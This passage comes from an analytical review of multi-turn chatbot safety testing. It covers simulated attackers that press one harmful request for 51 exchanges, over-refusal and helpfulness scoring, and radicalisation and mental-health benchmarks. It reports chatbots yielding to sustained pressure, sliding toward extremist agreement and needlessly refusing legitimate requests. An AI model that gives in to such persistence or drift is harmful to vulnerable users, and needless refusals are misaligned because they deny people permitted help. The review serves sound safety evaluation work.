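They generated 4,000 dialogues with each method, plus 4,000 ordinary ones for comparison, and a classifier marked every reply as offensive or not. With all three hostile users, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the dialogue went on, so testing only the first replies would have missed some of the chatbot's worst behaviour. However, the dialogues that ended early may have differed from the ones that continued.

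The more offensive replies the chatbot had given in a row, the more likely its next reply was to be offensive too. Perez and colleagues conclude that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies. This is plausible because a language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, but the same pattern can appear even if earlier replies have no effect on later ones. Suppose each reply has a 10% chance of being offensive in half the dialogues and a 60% chance in the other half, because the subjects differ. Overall, 35% of replies are offensive. The chance rises to 53% after one offensive reply and 59% after two in a row, because a dialogue with a run of offensive replies is probably from the half with the 60% chance.

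Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by replacing an early offensive reply with a harmless one and letting the dialogue continue. Perez and colleagues advise ending an offensive dialogue as soon as possible, which makes sense under either explanation.

### One request and 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis used much longer conversations. Their simulated user has one harmful goal and keeps pursuing it, even after the tested model has given a harmful reply. They used two opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building weapons. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each model played both the assistant and the user, with different instructions for each role. The researchers used Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, to judge every reply.

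In the shorter experiment, the assistant writes two replies to the opening request, the simulated user writes two responses to each reply, and the branching continues to depth 11, the assistant's sixth reply. Each tree ends in 2,048 replies. Salmani and Lewis grew ten trees for every combination of model and request and judged every reply. Because the number of branches doubles with every message, a complete tree to depth 101 would end in about 2.5 × 10³⁰ replies, so for the longer experiment they followed 2,500 single paths for each combination.

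The table gives the share of replies that the classifier judged safe.

| Model | Request | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

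On average, the safe-response rate was 96% at the first reply, 49% at the sixth and 30.5% at the 51st. About 70% of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a six-exchange test would have shown most of it, but not that the models continued to get worse.

The first-reply rates are imprecise because each is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. This is why every rate is a multiple of 5%. A model that gave an unsafe first reply 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of giving 20 safe ones. The longer experiment should have produced 2,500 first replies per combination, but the paper lists the same rates for it, so they presumably come from the trees. The later falls are much too large for this imprecision to matter.

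Between 56% and 85% of the 51st replies were unsafe, depending on the combination, so at least that share of conversations contained an unsafe reply.

### Why the models got worse

Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused the decline. The number of exchanges, the repeated requests and the model's earlier concessions increase together, and the study has no control conversation of equal length on a harmless subject.

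Salmani and Lewis have some evidence that the user's messages weren't simply becoming more harmful. The classifier labeled a growing share of those messages safe, and starting around the 15th to 20th exchange, the share stayed near or above half for much of the conversation. The assistant's replies became less safe over the same period. But they point out that a message such as "And what comes after that?" can look harmless and still serve a harmful goal. A model trained to be a helpful assistant might also drift out of its role as an attacker after dozens of messages, though they did not test for this.

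The classifier may also account for part of the decline. A flat refusal is easy to recognise as safe, but a reply that discusses the subject without giving dangerous details is harder to judge. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies in the MultiBreak sample. If it did the same with late replies, the safe-response rate could fall to 40% even if none were harmful. This is an extreme case, and a newer version of the classifier may do better. Human labels for a few hundred late replies would show how much of the decline is real.

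Using the same model on both sides means that neither side faces a more capable opponent, but each score then depends on how well the model attacks as well as how well it resists. If Gemma is a more persuasive user than Llama, that will lower Gemma's own safety score. Salmani and Lewis say they aren't ranking the models, and the table isn't a sound basis for doing so. A ranking would have been more reasonable if all three models had faced the same simulated user.

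The study used two requests and three fairly small models, so it can show that a large decline is possible but not how common it is. It is also the clearest example of a long test on a single topic, in which a simulated user severely tests one refusal by pressing the same request for 51 exchanges. The study does not test whether the effect of this pressure would carry over to a different request, or whether a break to discuss something harmless would let the model recover.

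### Users who mean no harm

A simulated user can also have a harmless purpose. *Useless but Safe?* starts with 398 requests that only look harmful. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that the question is for a marketing course. A good model should become more helpful as the user explains, without giving out anything dangerous.

The researchers plan the type of each follow-up message in advance, and Gemini 3 Flash writes the words to fit the conversation. This makes the test a middle ground between using prewritten messages and letting a simulated user respond freely. It has 1,866 sequences of message types, ranging from two to six exchanges. The researchers ran three conversations at each of the five lengths for each of the 398 requests, which gave 5,970 conversations with an average of four exchanges. These are about as short as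 Anthropic's attacks, but the planned sequences let the researchers compare the effects of different message types.

For each request, they made a checklist of harmless facts that the user would want, with 18 items on average. The score for a conversation is the share of items that appear in at least one reply:

$$U = \frac{\text{items covered in any reply}}{\text{items on the checklist}}$$

These are the averages over the 14 models, including each conversation's worst harm rating on a scale from 1 to 5:

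| What the user does | Replies | Checklist covered | Worst harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the request only | 1 | 24% | 1.7 |
| States the harmless purpose with the request | 1 | 53% | 2.1 |
| Follows up without explaining the purpose | 2–6 | 35% | 2.4 |
| Explains the purpose in at least one follow-up | 2–6 | 60% | 3.2 |

The paper emphasises that 13 of the 14 models covered more of the checklist when the user explained gradually than when the user stated the purpose at the start. It suggests that accumulated context works better than an upfront explanation. But the model gets two to six replies to cover the checklist in the gradual version and only one in the upfront version. A fairer test would let the user ask ordinary follow-up questions after stating the purpose.

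The two kinds of longer conversation have the same range of lengths, which makes them easier to compare. Explaining the purpose raised coverage from 35% to 60%, so many of the early refusals were probably needless. It also raised the worst harm rating from 2.4 to 3.2. The simulated users were designed to be honest, but a model can't check whether a user is taking a marketing course, and someone with bad intentions could give the same explanation.

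Models differed greatly in how much harmful content came with the extra help. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of conversations with a harm rating of at least 4 rose from 7.9% after the first reply to 12.2% once the user had explained. For Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 9.4% to 65.0%. Some increase was likely, because the later figures cover more replies, but this doesn't explain the large difference between the models.

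Conversations that opened with a complete refusal ended with about the same harm rating as those that opened with a partial or fuller answer. When the user explained the purpose, these final ratings were between 3.0 and 3.3. By contrast, in the study of multilingual attacks described earlier, attacks rarely succeeded after a first refusal. The results may differ because the simulated users offered a believable reason to reconsider.

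The researchers also estimated the effect of each kind of message on how much of the checklist the next reply covered:

| Follow-up message | Change from the model's average, in points |
|---|---|
| Gives the harmless reason | +16.4 |
| Asks again and includes the reason | +14.9 |
| Moves to a related subtopic | +8.6 |
| Pushes back or rephrases, with no new reason | −7.1 |
| Hesitates | −14.9 |
| Acknowledges the reply | −16.1 |

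Giving the reason without repeating the request produced slightly more useful information than asking again, and increased harm less than half as much. The paper interprets the low scores for hesitation as a sign that models are more suspicious of users who pause than of users who push back. A simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything, so the next reply is unlikely to cover the checklist. The low score for changing subtopic could have a similar cause, since the new question may be about facts that aren't on the list.

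### Harms that develop gradually

In some conversations, the user never makes a clearly harmful request. For example, the user might complain about a group of people, and the chatbot might agree a little more strongly each time. The Christchurch Call Foundation built a benchmark called Elevate to test for this. The foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand.

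*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (Windeler and Rice, July 2026) describes the method of a study whose results were not yet out. Researchers use public evidence about people vulnerable to radicalisation to write messages that such a person might send. A panel of experts, some of whom have worked with people leaving violent extremism, checks that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then talks to each chatbot, and judges score the conversation as a whole.

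In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Rice told Jankowicz (2026) that the foundation tested 11 chatbots. In some scenarios, the user looks for information about extremist ideas, and the chatbot has to recognise when it should refuse or leave something out. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making the user's views more extreme. A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. Rice said the foundation did not require a unanimous verdict because people disagree about what counts as harm when a user is far from planning an attack.

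Scoring the whole conversation suits this kind of harm because ten mildly sympathetic replies can be harmful together even if none is harmful alone. Judges could also mark where a chatbot began to give in.

For ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a think tank report on antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate, human analysts played the user and adapted their messages to the chatbots' replies. According to *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, they ran 180 tests of ten exchanges each across ten systems. The companion chatbot Nomi gradually conceded to a user who blamed feminism for harming men, and after ten exchanges it said it would no longer defend feminism. This method benefits from human judgement about what to say next, but trained analysts looking for failures may not behave like the people whose radicalisation they are imitating.

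Mental-health conversations raise a similar problem, because a chatbot's first response to a person in distress may be much better than its later ones. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, a 2026 paper, cites JMedEthicBench, a set of 50,000 adversarial medical conversations with 27 models, in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0. The paper also proposes a test that would follow simulated therapy over 20 turns to check whether the model's clinical position, risk assessment and emotional tone stay consistent. A model could fail by supporting a person's account of a trauma early on and dismissing it later, even if a judge would call each reply safe on its own.

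*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies with scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts. It examined how chatbots respond when a user rejects their suggestion to get help, which a single-message test can't show. Because the user's messages are fixed, a message declining help makes little sense if the chatbot never suggested any. The study tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies often add to their apps, so the apps might respond differently.

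Judges in such tests need to assess more than whether the chatbot notices a problem. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

*Useless but Safe?* directly checks how natural its simulated users sound. Three annotators rated 425 messages from 125 conversations, and a majority judged 82.1% of the messages natural. All three judged 2.6% unnatural. If every message had an independent 82.1% chance of seeming natural, all the follow-ups would seem natural in about 55% of conversations with three follow-ups and about 37% of those with five.

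A message can also read naturally but be an odd thing to say at that point in the conversation. The annotators saw the conversation history, which helps in judging this, but they didn't compare the simulated users with real people who had the same aim. The researchers argue that a language model left free to write the user's side would produce fluent but unrealistic messages, which is one reason they planned the moves.

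Perez and colleagues made a more direct comparison, though only for opening questions, between machine-written questions and 2,598 that crowdworkers had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. About 36% of the crowdworkers' questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to the chatbot's offensive replies to automated questions, 37 appeared nowhere in the crowdworkers' dataset. These results support using both kinds of attacker, but also show that a simulated user may be a poor guide to what human attackers usually say.

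A simulated attacker can become repetitive if researchers train it only to succeed. One version in the same study drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A version with a stronger penalty for departing from its earlier style was about as varied and effective as the crowdworkers. Researchers therefore have to check a simulated user's range of subjects and tactics, even if it can produce any number of conversations.

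Salmani and Lewis's simulated user is also more persistent than real people usually are, because it never gets bored, satisfied or discouraged. Real people often stop, and few WildChat conversations go beyond ten exchanges. A very persistent user is a reasonable model of a determined attacker, but the safe-response rate at the 51st reply applies only to people who get that far. Salmani and Lewis suggest testing human attackers in future work.

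Using real messages is one way around the problem. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests models on later messages from 229 WildChat conversations, each with two to five exchanges. It selects conversations that started cleanly and had their first violation later. They are useful for finding harms that a first-message test would miss, but because of how they were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often conversations go wrong as they get longer.

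None of the tests with simulated users covers how a real person might move between unrelated subjects. Salmani and Lewis's user has one goal, and the subtopics in *Useless but Safe?* all serve the original purpose. Windeler and Rice's description of their method doesn't mention unrelated conversation before or between the risky messages. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a grievance for an hour might also ask it for a recipe or help with a job application, and those exchanges could interrupt the escalation or make the user trust the chatbot more.

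Researchers could instruct simulated users to change the subject. For example, the library's simulated visitor might spend four exchanges on the ending of *The Lamp at Harrow Point*, then four on a neighbour's borrowing record. At eight exchanges each, the 65,000 dialogues needed to test every ordered pair of 20 topics would require about 520,000 replies from the tested model, fewer than the 765,000 already in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations.
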